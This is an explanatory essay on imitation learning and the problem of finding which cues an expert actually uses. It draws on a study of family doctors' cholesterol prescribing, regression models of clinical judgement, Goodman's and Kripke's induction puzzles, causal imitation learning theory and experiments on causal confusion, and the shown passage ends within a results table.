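# Learning from expert demonstrations: finding out which information the expert uses, and how far experts can say

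## What a demonstration shows and what it leaves out

Learning from demonstration means learning a task by studying what someone good at it has done. Medical students and many robots learn partly this way. In machine learning, the usual name is imitation learning. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines it as acquiring a policy (a rule that assigns an action to each situation) by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents. The learner needs a record of situations and of what the expert did in them. The expert need not explain anything, which is much of the method's appeal. But the lack of explanation also causes a problem, because the record contains everything somebody wrote down about each situation, while the expert may have responded to only a little of it.

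### Thirteen facts about a patient

In the spring of 1993 psychologists from the University of Plymouth took a portable computer to 35 family doctors in and around the city. Evans, Harries and colleagues (1995), in *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies*, describe the task. The screen showed 130 imaginary patients, one after another, all with raised cholesterol. For each patient the doctor clicked on a line between 0% and 100% to show how likely they would be to prescribe a lipid-lowering drug, which reduces fats in the blood and so the risk of heart disease. The doctors were to assume that the patient had already had the usual advice on diet and smoking, and that they could not pass the decision to a consultant. Harries (1995), in *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, her doctoral thesis, prints one of the patients in full:

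| Item on the screen | Values it could take | This patient |
|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol level | 6.5 to 8.0 mmol/l | 7.4 |
| Hypertension (high blood pressure) | no; well controlled; poorly controlled | well controlled |
| Age | 30 to 60 | 43 |
| Sex | female; male | male |
| Occupation | a job title, chosen by social class | lavatory cleaner |
| Evidence of arteriosclerosis (hardened arteries) | no; yes | yes |
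| Smoker | no; occasional; regular; heavy | regular |
| Diabetes | no; well controlled; poorly controlled | no |
| Compliance with advice on diet | no; some; yes | no |
| Weight | under; normal; over; obese; very obese | very obese |
| Attitude to treatment | opposed; cautious; open to advice; requesting treatment | opposed |
| Family history of coronary heart disease | none; second-degree relative; first-degree relative | none |
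| Personality | cooperative; passive; demanding | demanding |

Suppose a newcomer to the practice, or a computer program, has to learn to prescribe as one of these doctors does, using only her 130 patients and the mark she gave each one. The newcomer and the program are both imitation learners. The doctor is the exemplar, the person whose decisions the learner copies because it takes her to be good at the task. Each patient, with the doctor's mark, is a demonstration. Each of the thirteen items is a cue, a piece of information available in the case.

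These demonstrations carry more information than usual, because a mark of 35% gives some information about how close the doctor came to prescribing. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis point out that an imitation learner normally receives only the action the expert chose. When a driver turns right at a crossroads, for example, the learner receives "turn right" but no sign of whether the driver hesitated. Harries explains that the team included both clinically relevant and irrelevant information about the Plymouth patients, and kept cholesterol within a range where no doctor would prescribe, or refuse to, on that figure alone.

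The simplest way for a machine to learn from such a file is behavioural cloning: train a model to predict the exemplar's action from the recorded case, then let the model act. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lays the procedure out in steps. The engineer collects the demonstrations, chooses a form of model, chooses a loss (a number that grows as the model's actions depart from the expert's), and adjusts the model until the loss is small. If we simplify each mark to a yes or a no, a common choice of loss is

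$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{130} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid x_i)$$

where $x_i$ stands for the thirteen cue values of patient $i$, $a_i$ for what the doctor decided, and $\pi_\theta(a_i \mid x_i)$ for the probability that the model, with its adjustable numbers $\theta$, gives to that decision. The loss falls to zero when the model gives every one of the doctor's decisions a probability of one.

The formula does not refer to the cues the doctor used, so a model that reaches her decisions from the wrong cues gets the same score on these patients as one that reaches them from the right cues. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) states that the method assumes the expert acts optimally and that the correct action for any state follows directly from the demonstrations. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, low error on the demonstrations does not guarantee success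 once the model acts on its own, because success depends on whether the demonstrations covered the situations it meets.

### Five meanings of "attends to"

"What the doctor attends to" has at least five meanings, and information can fit one without fitting another, so the phrase is too ambiguous to define what the learner should find out.

The weakest claim about a cue is that it was available. Occupation was on the screen for all 130 patients, but a doctor in a hurry might never have looked at that line. A slightly stronger claim is that she looked at the cue. But she can look at the word "demanding" without noticing it, because she is still thinking about the cholesterol figure, and a moment later be unable to describe the patient's personality.

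Suppose that she does notice the words "lavatory cleaner", and perhaps even pictures the man, but gives him exactly the mark she would have given a barrister. Then the cue didn't affect her decision, even though she was aware of it.

A cue can also change the decision. Suppose she gives this patient 30%, but would have given him 55% if he had been requesting treatment instead of opposing it, with everything else on the screen the same. She might well defend letting his attitude affect her decision, because a patient who does not want a drug is unlikely to go on taking it. But suppose his weight also lowers the percentage because very obese patients exasperate her. If asked, she would not call that a good reason. She may also sincerely regard family history as an important reason to prescribe, and teach it to her students, yet rate patients as though that line were blank.

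Each of these meanings does not always require the one before it, since a cue may influence someone who never consciously noticed it. Researchers have still needed some such distinctions. Harries has separate glossary entries for a cue (information available), cue selection (in one of her tasks, the doctors saw only the cues they chose to reveal), cue use, and the importance that doctors state afterwards.

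A learner who must act in new cases needs to know which cues changed the decision. A new patient will differ in some way from every recorded patient, and the learner has to judge whether the difference matters. Knowing that the doctor looked at the patient's attitude does not tell the learner what she would have done if he had been more willing. A cue is a used cue if changing it, with all else held fixed, would change the exemplar's decision in some cases. The definition does not require a change in every case because weight, for instance, might affect the decision only for borderline patients. Formally, let $f(x)$ be the decision she usually makes on cue values $x$, since doctors are not perfectly consistent. Cue $j$ is used when there are two possible patients $x$ and $x'$ who differ only in cue $j$ and for whom $f(x) \neq f(x')$. A nuisance cue is correlated with her decisions in the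 record but does not influence them.

What the doctor endorses still matters for deciding what to copy. A learner who reproduces her use of every cue will also reproduce her exasperation with obese patients, and whether that should be copied depends on what she would stand by or what is medically sound. Predicting her next decision, however, requires knowing the cues she actually uses, including the embarrassing ones.

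### Why copy anyone

We need the doctor's marks because the right way to prescribe is often hard to write down. *Physical AI* gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup, which people can show far more easily than they can specify. Harries notes that by 1993 the use of lipid-lowering drugs had long been in dispute, and that none of her prescribing tasks had an ideal standard to compare the doctors with. When nobody can supply the right answers, the decisions of someone who seems good at the job are a natural substitute.

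Han argues in *Why do We Need to Employ Exemplars in Moral Education?* that the history of computing supports teaching people by example. Programs that diagnosed patients by fixed if-then rules did acceptably on well-defined problems but poorly on cases the rules didn't cover, and programs that learned from examples have outperformed them. However, this comparison is about how well the programs predict, and a program can predict well without using the information an expert uses.

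Copying also means choosing whom to copy, and people seem able to do this before they have any theory of what makes someone good. Zagzebski (2013), in *Moral exemplars in theory and practice*, builds an ethical theory on that ability. She models it on how a word like "gold" works. People could talk about gold successfully for millennia before anyone knew its atomic structure, because the word meant roughly "whatever is the same element as that", said while pointing at a piece of it. She proposes that good persons are, in the same way, persons like *that*. We pick them out by admiration, an emotion we can trust when it survives reflection, and we can pick them out correctly even if we are quite wrong about what makes them good. When we point to Confucius or Francis of Assisi, we leave open which of his properties are essential to his goodness. She allows that the people we admire might turn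 out to have no deep trait in common.

Zagzebski writes about the moral goodness of whole persons, and skill at prescribing is a much smaller thing. As in any workplace, though, a junior doctor admires the senior partner long before she can say what the partner does differently. This becomes a problem when the junior has to act alone. Zagzebski defines a right act, in given circumstances, as what the admirable person would take to be most favoured by the balance of reasons in those circumstances. To apply this definition when the admirable person is absent, the junior must know which features of the circumstances that person would count as reasons, and she can't learn that from admiration alone. Zagzebski leaves it to observation, by which she means stories about exemplars as well as psychology and neuroscience. But people who tell such stories usually say what the exemplar noticed and why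 she acted, and a file of 130 marks doesn't contain that information.

Hindocha and Badea (2021), in *Moral exemplars for the virtuous machine*, propose that clinicians serve as the moral exemplars for medical machine learning. They argue that ethical theories based on duties or on maximising benefit are hard to apply in a clinic, where a doctor owes time both to the patient in front of her and to everyone in the waiting room. Medical students cope by emulating experienced practitioners, and a machine could likewise acquire good habits by imitation, "without needing a thorough theoretical understanding of action".

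That may be so, but somebody still has to decide which information the machine should respond to when it imitates the clinician, and Hindocha and Badea offer no method for finding out. One of their own examples, McDougall's worry about algorithms that ignore what patients value, shows why this matters. If most of the cancer patients in the training data chose further chemotherapy, the algorithm may recommend it to someone who would much prefer supportive care, unless the patient's wishes are among its inputs. Those wishes helped to settle the treatment in the original consultations, but only the treatment was recorded. Hindocha and Badea agree with McDougall that designers should build patients' values in from the start. That is sensible, and it works in this case because everyone already knows that the missing information matters.

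As another defence, Hindocha and Badea ask how much it matters that nobody can explain how the machine reached its conclusion if testing has confirmed that the conclusion is the best option for the patient. It may not matter very much for patients like those in the tests. The question gets harder under distribution shift, a difference between the cases a learner trained on and those it meets when it acts. Hindocha and Badea expect plenty of distribution shift, since they argue that human exemplars will never become redundant because new diseases and treatments keep bringing new dilemmas.

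### The act and the rule behind it

Writers on moral education distinguish imitation from emulation. Han explains that imitating means copying a behaviour on the spot, while emulating means learning the rules behind it, forming a general strategy of one's own and applying that in new situations. For example, the senior partner might withhold the drug from a wavering patient because he will see her again next month. A locum who leaves on Friday could copy him exactly and be wrong to do so, because the locum won't be there for that visit. Zagzebski similarly advises trying to acquire an exemplar's traits before copying the exemplar's acts, since a particular act may not suit the learner's position.

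In *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines*, Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and colleagues (2019) began translating Zagzebski's theory into a formal logic that a machine could use. They require the machine to learn traits, "and not just simple individual actions", from a small number of observations. This is hard because, in their logic, a generalisation of some statements is any set of statements that entails all of them, and many different sets can meet this definition. In a short enough file, for example, "she prescribes whenever cholesterol is above 7" and "she prescribes to every man over forty" might both yield every prescription.

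A model trained by behavioural cloning learns a rule that it can apply to patients it has never seen, but the rule need not be the doctor's. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis contrast learning "how" an expert acts with learning "why", and assign the "why" to inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer the objective the expert is pursuing. Knowing the objective does not identify the cues the expert uses, because two doctors may both want to prevent heart attacks but rely on quite different facts about the patient.

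A learner can try to find out which cues a doctor uses in three obvious ways. The learner can infer them from the doctor's decisions, but if cues rise and fall together in the record, as age and blood pressure do among real patients, several rules will fit equally well. The learner can ask the doctor, but she may honestly name cues that had no influence on her, as many of the doctors in Plymouth did. Or the learner can watch where the doctor looks and what further information she searches for, but may mistake a cue she only inspected for one that influenced her decision.

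## Why decisions alone do not reveal the inputs behind them

A learner who studies only an exemplar's decisions faces what philosophers of science call underdetermination, which means that several explanations fit all the evidence and the learner cannot tell from it which is right. The Plymouth doctors had thirteen cues on the screen, and each was either used or not, which makes $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ possible sets of used cues. In general, $n$ cues give $2^n$ sets, so each extra cue doubles the number.

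Each set of cues also allows many rules. Two yes/no cues distinguish four kinds of patient, and a rule assigns "prescribe" or "withhold" to each kind, so there are sixteen possible rules, ten of which use both cues.

We will assume for now that the doctor never slips, and treat her marks as a simple yes or no. We can then rule out any of these sets of cues if two patients who match on every cue in it received different decisions. If she prescribed for one 43-year-old man and not for another with the same cholesterol level, then age, sex and cholesterol can't be all she uses. But adding cues to a set that passes this test never makes it fail, because patients who match on the larger set also match on the smaller one. So the record can show that the doctor uses something besides age and sex, but it can't show that she ignores occupation unless it covers the combinations of the other cues very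 thoroughly. Even if every item on the Plymouth screen could take only two values, there would be 8,192 possible patients, and 130 is less than 2% of them.

Correlated cues make it even harder to tell from decisions which inputs an expert used. If two cues have the same value for every recorded patient, we can swap one for the other in any rule and the rule will fit the decisions equally well. Real cues seldom match perfectly, but cues that nearly match are almost as hard to tell apart.

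### Diabetes or the appointment

Suppose a medical practice's files record whether each patient has diabetes and whether the patient has an appointment at the diabetes clinic. The two answers match for 99% of patients. The doctor's rule is to prescribe a certain drug to patients with diabetes and to no one else, regardless of appointments, but in 10% of cases she slips and does the opposite. The learner is given this error rate and initially assigns equal probability to two hypotheses, that she decides by diabetes and that she decides by appointment.

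Most patients have both diabetes and an appointment, or neither. For them the two rules recommend the same thing, and the doctor does it with probability 0.9 whichever rule she follows, so the learner finds out nothing about which it is. The informative patients are those for whom the items disagree, such as a newly diagnosed woman whom nobody has booked in yet. If the doctor prescribes for her, that decision had probability 0.9 under the diabetes rule and 0.1 under the appointment rule. The likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other, is therefore 9. After $k$ such patients whom the doctor decided by diabetes and $m$ whom she decided by appointment,

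$$\text{odds on the diabetes rule} = \text{odds at the start} \times 9^{\,k-m}$$

The probability that a hundred demonstrations include no patient of this kind is $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$, so more than a third of learners with a hundred demonstrations would have no evidence about which rule she follows. Meeting five such patients would take 500 demonstrations on average. A behavioural clone that has learned the appointment rule still agrees with the doctor on 89.2% of patients, against 90% for a clone with the right rule, and few engineers would worry about a difference this small.

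Choosing the right cases helps the learner far more than collecting more of them. Suppose the learner makes up five patients on paper, with diabetes and the appointment disagreeing in every one, and asks the doctor to decide each case. She decides four by diabetes and slips on the other. The odds are now $9^{4-1} = 729$ to 1 in favour of the diabetes rule. She will decide at least four of the five by diabetes 92% of the time, so this result isn't unusually lucky, and the chance that most of the five favour the wrong rule is under 1%.

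The five paper patients are informative because they involve an intervention, which means setting a cue to a chosen value, independently of the other cues, to see whether the decision changes. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives a matching definition from the mathematics of causation, in which an intervention fixes a variable at a constant in place of whatever process would normally determine it. A diagnosis normally leads to an appointment, but for the paper patients the learner decides who has an appointment.

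Interventions have limits too. Changing one cue for one patient tests that cue only for that patient. With thirteen yes/no cues, a learner could write one basic patient and thirteen variants, fourteen descriptions in all, and still miss the influence of weight if weight matters only in borderline cases and the basic patient isn't borderline. Testing every combination would take 8,192 descriptions. A doctor may also react to the oddness of a combination. If a man has a clinic appointment but no diabetes, she might conclude that his file contains a mistake. Finally, a learner can vary only the cues he has thought of.

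If the learner never runs such a test, a wrong rule may do no harm until the distribution shifts and the cues stop agreeing. If the hospital closed its diabetes clinic, nobody would have an appointment, so the clone with the appointment rule would withhold the drug from every patient with diabetes. The doctor, whose rule hasn't changed, would still prescribe it to nine in ten of them. In a population where the cues disagree half the time, the clone would match her decisions on 50% of patients, no better than a coin toss. A driving program that brakes because the brake light is on has the same defect.

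### Formulas that fit without describing

Psychologists met a version of this problem when they began to fit formulas to clinicians' judgements. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, considered judges who receive all their information as numbers or ratings. He modelled each judge's conclusion $J$ as a weighted sum of the cues:

$$J = A_1X_1 + A_2X_2 + \dots + A_kX_k$$

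where the $X$s are the values of the cues and the $A$s are the weights that make the sum fit the judge's conclusions as closely as possible. One judge estimated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information. The best weighted sum correlated .948 with the judge's estimates, where 1 would be a perfect match. Hoffman had the judges repeat the task some days later, and the reliability of this judge's own estimates was .876, so hardly anything was left for a better formula to predict.

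Even so, Hoffman denied that a close fit shows how the judge thinks. In his example, one formula adds two scores, $X + Y$, and another takes the square root of $X^2 + Y^2 + 2XY$. As long as the scores are positive, the two formulas always give the same answer, so no decision could show which one the judge was using. Hoffman called a model "paramorphic" if it reproduces a person's judgements but not necessarily the mental process behind them. He took the term from mineralogy. Aragonite and calcite have the same chemical formula, that of calcium carbonate, but different crystal structures, and when aragonite turns into calcite, mineralogists call the result a paramorph.

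A learner can accept this, because two formulas that agree about every possible patient are equally good to copy. A more serious problem is that a formula can fit the record by giving weight to a cue the judge never used. Hoffman shows how easily this can happen with an example in which one cue correlates .4 with the judgements, a second cue does not correlate with them at all, and the two cues correlate .707 with each other. Standard regression, the usual method for finding the best weights, then gives the first cue a weight of .8 and the second a weight of −.566. Hoffman points out that the second cue would get this weight even if the judge had never seen it.

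He proposed a correction, which he called relative weight:

$$w_i = \frac{\beta_i\, r_i}{R^2}$$

Here $\beta_i$ is the regression weight of cue $i$, $r_i$ is its correlation with the judgements, and $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the judgements that the whole formula predicts. The irrelevant cue now gets a relative weight of zero. Hoffman also considered a judge who estimates intelligence from school grades and ignores the father's IQ, although the two cues are correlated. By his algebra, the father's IQ also gets zero.

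The algebra is correct, but it assumes the correlations are known exactly, and a learner has to estimate them from a limited number of cases. When half the patients have diabetes and the appointment agrees with the diagnosis 99% of the time, the two cues correlate .98. The margin of error on each weight is then about five times what it would be for uncorrelated cues, and the learner needs about 25 times as many patients to reduce it to that level. Relative weights also can't help if the cue the expert used is missing from the record. If nobody wrote down the school grades, the analysis will assign much of their weight to the father's IQ.

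Robyn Dawes, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, found a more serious problem with inferring an expert's priorities from a formula. Several studies had shown that a weighted sum fitted to an expert's predictions often predicts the real outcome better than the expert does. Dawes had explained this by saying that the formula keeps the expert's sound principles and drops the effects of headaches and boredom. He withdrew that explanation in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972). He had asked a research assistant to replace the experts' weights with random ones, keeping only the direction in which each cue should count. They made 10,000 such formulas for each task. On average, the random formulas did about as well as those fitted to the experts.

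Dawes and Bernard Corrigan reviewed these results in 1974, and Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, set them out five years later. The figures are average correlations with the true outcome:

| What the judges predicted | The judges themselves | Formulas fitted to the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether psychiatric patients were neurotic or psychotic | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 |
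| Psychology students' grades (judges from Illinois) | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 |
| Psychology students' grades (judges from Oregon) | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 |
| Values that experimenters had given to ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 |

These correlations measure success at predicting outcomes, and a learner who wants to reproduce the judge's decisions has a different target. But the explanation applies to both. Weighted sums of the same cues tend to rank cases similarly, provided that each cue counts in the same direction. Dawes notes that $X + 2Y$ and $2X + Y$ correlate .80 even when $X$ and $Y$ have nothing to do with each other. If $X$ and $Y$, measured on the same scale, correlate with each other by an amount $r$, the correlation between the two sums is

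$$\frac{4 + 5r}{5 + 4r}$$

which comes to .93 when $r$ is .5 and to .99 when $r$ is .9. So if one doctor cares twice as much about cholesterol as about blood pressure and her partner has the opposite priorities, the two may rank the practice's patients in nearly the same order. A learner could copy either of them quite well and have no idea which cue she cares about more.

Dawes himself concluded that weighted sums are very useful for making decisions but are "lousy models of human judgment", because they fit almost any data. One of Hoffman's psychologists, D, rated people's sociability from eight personality scores. He explained that he looked for patterns, with some scores mattering only when two of them were both extreme. A formula that followed his description correlated .88 with his ratings, while a plain weighted sum correlated .91. These correlations don't show whether D's judgment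 was simpler than he believed, as Hoffman suspected, or whether he did look for patterns and a weighted sum happens to mimic them well.

The random formulas already contained suitable cues, weighted in the right direction, so flexibility about weights helps only a learner who knows what to look at. Dawes thinks experts are best at knowing what to look at. He cites a study by Einhorn in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. The doctors' overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression formula that combined the separate features the same doctors had noted did. If this is typical, a learner who copies only experts' final verdicts misses their stronger skill, which is picking out the relevant features.

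### Green, grue and plus

Nelson Goodman's new riddle of induction is a reason to doubt that data alone could ever reveal the inputs, however many decisions we record. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* describes a gemmologist who has examined many emeralds before some time $t$ and found them all green. Goodman's word "grue" applies to anything that someone examines before $t$ and finds green, and to anything else that is blue. Every emerald she has examined is therefore grue as well as green, so her observations support "all emeralds are grue" exactly as much as "all emeralds are green". Yet the first hypothesis implies that the next emerald she examines after $t$ will be blue, and the second that it will be green.

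The doctor could likewise be deciding by diabetes until the end of this year and by the appointment from then on. All her decisions to date fit that rule. Nobody would believe it, but it's hard to say why not. Goodman argued that we can't rule it out for mentioning a date, as "grue" does, because which terms need a date depends on the language we start from. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before $t$ and green otherwise. For people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words, "green" needs a date in its definition, since a green thing is grue if examined before $t$ and bleen otherwise. The two languages are symmetrical, so no test of a rule's wording will pick out the sensible rule.

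Goodman's discussion also explains what kind of generalisation the learner needs. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity gives us some reason to think that all copper does, but finding that one man in a room is a third son gives us no reason to think that the others are. Even if they all happened to be third sons, we couldn't infer that another man would have been one if he had walked in. "Every patient with a clinic appointment got the drug" might be true of a practice's files by accident in the same way. Whether a doctor used a cue is defined by what the doctor would have done if the cue had been different, so the learner needs a generalisation like the one about copper.

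Goodman's own solution was to prefer, among hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well, the one with the better entrenched terms. "Green" is better entrenched than "grue" because people have relied on it in far more predictions. Dorst (2014) remarks in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* that this solution has received surprisingly little attention. Applied to the practice, it favours the diabetes rule, because doctors have long explained prescriptions by diagnoses. That seems right, but the support comes from what the learner already knew about medicine. Relying on entrenchment could also mislead him about the most interesting exemplars, those who have noticed something their colleagues haven't.

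Saul Kripke extended the problem in his 1982 book on Wittgenstein. Suppose someone has never added a number as large as 57. We ask her for 68 plus 57, and she says 125. A sceptic objects that by "plus" she may always have meant "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All her past sums fit both operations, but if she meant quus, she should have said 5. Goodman asked which prediction the evidence supports, while Kripke's sceptic asks whether any fact about her, including everything that ever went through her mind, makes it true that she meant plus.

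Kripke considers the natural answer that she was disposed to say 125, and objects that people are also disposed to make mistakes, so a disposition can't settle which answer would be correct. On his reading, Wittgenstein accepts that there is no such fact, and holds that we credit people with following a rule when their answers agree with their community's. Philosophers still disagree about whether the argument is good and whether it is Wittgenstein's.

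A learner who only wants to predict the doctor can mostly ignore Kripke's puzzle, since our definition of a used cue depends on what she would decide, not on what she means. But the puzzle still matters when the learner tries to identify her mistakes. The worked example assumed that one decision in ten was a mistake, but the same decisions would fit a doctor who never makes mistakes and follows a rule full of strange exceptions. Showing her the same patients again would help, because a random mistake is unlikely to recur, while an exception in her rule should. If she makes the same apparent mistake every time, though, the learner needs some idea of what she is trying to do to decide whether it is a mistake.

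### Does the simplest rule win?

Most people respond to these puzzles by recommending the simplest rule that fits. This advice is hard to avoid in practice, because a learner who treated every rule that fits as equally plausible could never predict anything about a new kind of patient. Preferring simple rules excludes those that change at the end of the year, at least for speakers of ordinary English.

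Preferring simpler rules doesn't help with the rival rules that cause trouble in practice. The diabetes rule and the appointment rule are equally simple, because each uses one yes/no cue. If the learner starts out preferring one of them, seeing patients whose cues agree won't correct that preference, because each such patient has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds between the rules unchanged. He will keep the preference and may well think he learned it from the doctor.

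Simplicity also depends on how the file is laid out. Suppose the appointment is a single tick in a box, while a reader has to work out the diagnosis from two blood results and a list of medicines. The appointment rule is then much shorter when written in terms of what the file contains. Goodman's point about "green" applies here too, and a hospital's computer department could create such a layout by accident.

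Finally, the expert's own rule may not be simple. Suppose a doctor uses family history only when everything else leaves her undecided. If few patients in the file are borderline, a rule without family history will fit her decisions almost perfectly, and a learner who prefers simple rules will leave out family history even though she uses it. His rule will probably predict her decisions well for similar patients, so preferring simplicity is reasonable for that purpose. But a rule's simplicity is poor evidence that it would still predict her decisions if somebody changed a cue.

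### Cues the learner cannot see

In the examples so far, the record included the cue the doctor used, but often it doesn't. The cancer patients' wishes, for instance, shaped their treatment but were missing from the training data. The learner then can't find the cue by analyzing the record, and the question becomes whether he can do as well as the doctor without it.

Zhang and colleagues answer this with a test on a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects. Their own example is a driver who watches the tail lights ahead while a drone films the traffic from above, but a clinic will do as well. Let the doctor's prescription depend on the patient's cholesterol, which is in the file, and on the patient's wishes, which are not. Let the outcome depend on all three:

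- cholesterol → prescription, and cholesterol → outcome
- wishes → prescription, and wishes → outcome
- prescription → outcome

The file doesn't contain the outcome either, so nobody can use it to work out how well a policy would do. The learner has to assume that the doctor gets good results and try to match them. Zhang and colleagues call her results imitable if the learner can compute, from the record and the graph, a policy that is certain to produce the same distribution of outcomes as hers.

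The test goes as follows. Delete every arrow that leaves the prescription. Any connection that remains between prescription and outcome must run through something else, such as a common cause. Now look for a set $Z$ of cues, all of them available to the learner and none of them affected by the prescription, such that holding $Z$ fixed blocks every remaining connection. In symbols, with $X$ for the prescription, $Y$ for the outcome and $G_{\underline{X}}$ for the graph without the deleted arrows,

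$$(Y \perp X \mid Z)_{G_{\underline{X}}}$$

Zhang and colleagues prove that the doctor's results are imitable if and only if such a set exists. If it does, the learner should prescribe to patients with cue values $z$ as often as the doctor did, that is, with probability $P(x \mid z)$.

The clinic fails the test because holding cholesterol fixed still leaves a route from prescription to outcome through the patient's wishes, which the learner doesn't observe and so can't hold fixed. Suppose that half the patients at every cholesterol level want the drug, that the doctor gives it to exactly those patients, and that patients do well only when they get what they want. All her patients do well. The learner sees that she prescribes to half the patients at each level and does the same, but he picks them at random, so only half of his patients do well. Zhang and colleagues construct an example with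 the same result, in which perfectly cloning a perfect expert cuts the expected reward from 1 to 0.5.

If the graph has the doctor's tiredness in place of the patient's wishes, and tiredness affects patients only by making her prescribe less, then cholesterol alone now passes the test. The learner will treat different individuals from those she would have treated, but as many at each cholesterol level, so his patients will do as well as hers on average. A learner can therefore match an expert's results without discovering every cue the expert used, in this case tiredness.

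Or suppose the doctor learns of the patient's wishes only by reading a nurse's note, which is in the file. Holding the note and cholesterol fixed blocks the route through the wishes. The learner then has every direct cause of the doctor's decision, and there is no hidden influence on it. Zhang and colleagues show that these conditions are enough for imitation, and call the result a causal justification of behavioural cloning.

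All of this requires the graph. Whoever draws an arrow from "wishes" to "prescription" is claiming to know that the doctor uses the patient's wishes, which a learner with only her decisions doesn't know. The test also uses only the arrows. Zhang and colleagues show that the actual frequencies in a record sometimes make imitation possible where the arrows don't guarantee it.

Later theory weakens some of the demands and adds others. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, separate hidden cues that the expert sees from disturbances that she doesn't see either. They write the recorded action at time $t$ as

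$$a_t = \pi_E(s_t, u^o_t) + u^\varepsilon_t$$

where $s_t$ is the recorded situation, $u^o_t$ is what only the expert sees, $\pi_E$ is her policy, and $u^\varepsilon_t$ is the disturbance. To give this a clinical setting, imagine a doctor adjusting the dose of a blood-pressure drug at monthly visits while a shortage, unknown to her, leads the pharmacy to hand out less than she ordered. The file contains the doses that patients received. During the shortage their blood pressure goes up and the recorded doses go down, so a naive learner might conclude that she gives smaller doses to sicker patients.

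Shao and colleagues address this problem with an instrument, meaning a variable that predicts the current situation, is unrelated to the current disturbance, and affects the action only through the situation. Their instrument is the older part of the patient's history. Blood-pressure readings from well before the shortage help to predict today's reading and are unrelated to the shortage. The rest of the history also helps because it contains traces of what only the expert knew. If a doctor has kept a patient on an unusually low dose for a year, for example, she probably has a reason. The method requires the disturbance to die out within a known number of steps and to add to the action as the equation shows. The longer the disturbance lasts, the older the readings the learner must use, and the less they help to predict today's. Even when the method works, the learner obtains only the best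 guess at the expert's action given the history, and cannot identify the hidden cues themselves.

A learner who lacks some information can go wrong by using everything he does have, as Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) show in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*. In their example, a simulated ant-like robot moves through a maze. The expert knows which way the robot is facing and steers accordingly. The learner doesn't, but he has a compass, whose reading depends partly on the robot's direction and partly on a wind that nobody records. The wind also affects whether the robot reaches its goal. Among moments with the same compass reading, direction and wind are correlated, since a change in one must offset a change in the other. By using the compass, the learner therefore makes his steering depend on the wind, and when the wind later changes he walks into walls.

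In 2021, Kumor and others published a version of the graphical test for sequences of actions, which shows that the learner should leave the compass out. The full test is impractical for tasks with a thousand steps, so Tagor and colleagues apply it to a sliding window of recent steps. This is correct if influences fade within a limited time and the causes work the same way at every step. In their simulations, the new methods reached 90% of the expert's success rate on average, while methods that ignored causes almost always failed. However, the researchers knew the graph because they had built the hidden influences into the simulations, and nobody studying a real doctor would have that knowledge.

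If the expert is still available, a simpler option is to ask them about new situations. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that methods that do this can handle hidden cues well, but set them aside because in many settings no expert is available. A doctor who works nearby can usually answer, at least when the questions are limited to five patients described on paper.

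## Experiments with machines that copy experts

When an imitation learner relies on a nuisance cue instead of one the expert uses, researchers call the error causal misidentification, or causal confusion. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) were, as far as they knew, the first to tackle this error directly, in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. Their experts were computer programs, which made it much easier to tell whether a copy relied on the right inputs.

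Most of their evidence came from simulated tasks to which they had deliberately added a misleading cue. Researchers have since found the same error where nobody had added such a cue, including in robot policies trained on more than a million recorded episodes. They have also found it in programs that learn from preferences instead of actions. Some groups now ask teachers to point out the cues they use, instead of expecting the learner to work them out from demonstrations alone.

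### The brake light

De Haan and colleagues illustrate the error with a neural network that learns to drive from images of the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that brakes when the light is on will predict the driver's actions very well but drive badly on the road, because the light comes on only after somebody has braked. If the engineer covers the dashboard in every image, the network has to use something else that predicts braking, such as a pedestrian in front of the car, and it drives well.

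Cues like the brake light are common in any task that continues over time, because each action changes what the learner sees next. Medical records contain them too. If a doctor orders regular liver tests for patients on a certain drug, a recent liver test will predict that she renews the prescription, even though the prescription led to the test.

De Haan and colleagues used five simulated tasks: MountainCar, where a car must climb a steep hill; Hopper, a one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In each task they trained an expert program by trial and error and recorded it. They then trained two clones with identical networks on the same demonstrations. One clone also received the expert's previous action, shown in the Atari games as a small number on the screen. The other received random noise instead or, in the Atari games, the screen without the number.

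Both clones learned to predict the expert almost perfectly on demonstrations held back from training. With enough demonstrations, the clone without the previous action approached the expert's score. The clone with the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, it predicted the expert's moves better than the other clone but played worse. Engineers often choose the model with the lowest error on held-out demonstrations, which in Pong would have been the worse player.

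A number pasted onto a video game is artificial, so de Haan and colleagues also reproduce results that Wang and others published in 2019. Wang's team trained networks to drive in Grand Theft Auto V, a game with nearly photographic scenery. Both versions saw the road from above, and one also received the car's recent path:

| | With the recent path | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out demonstrations (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
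| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

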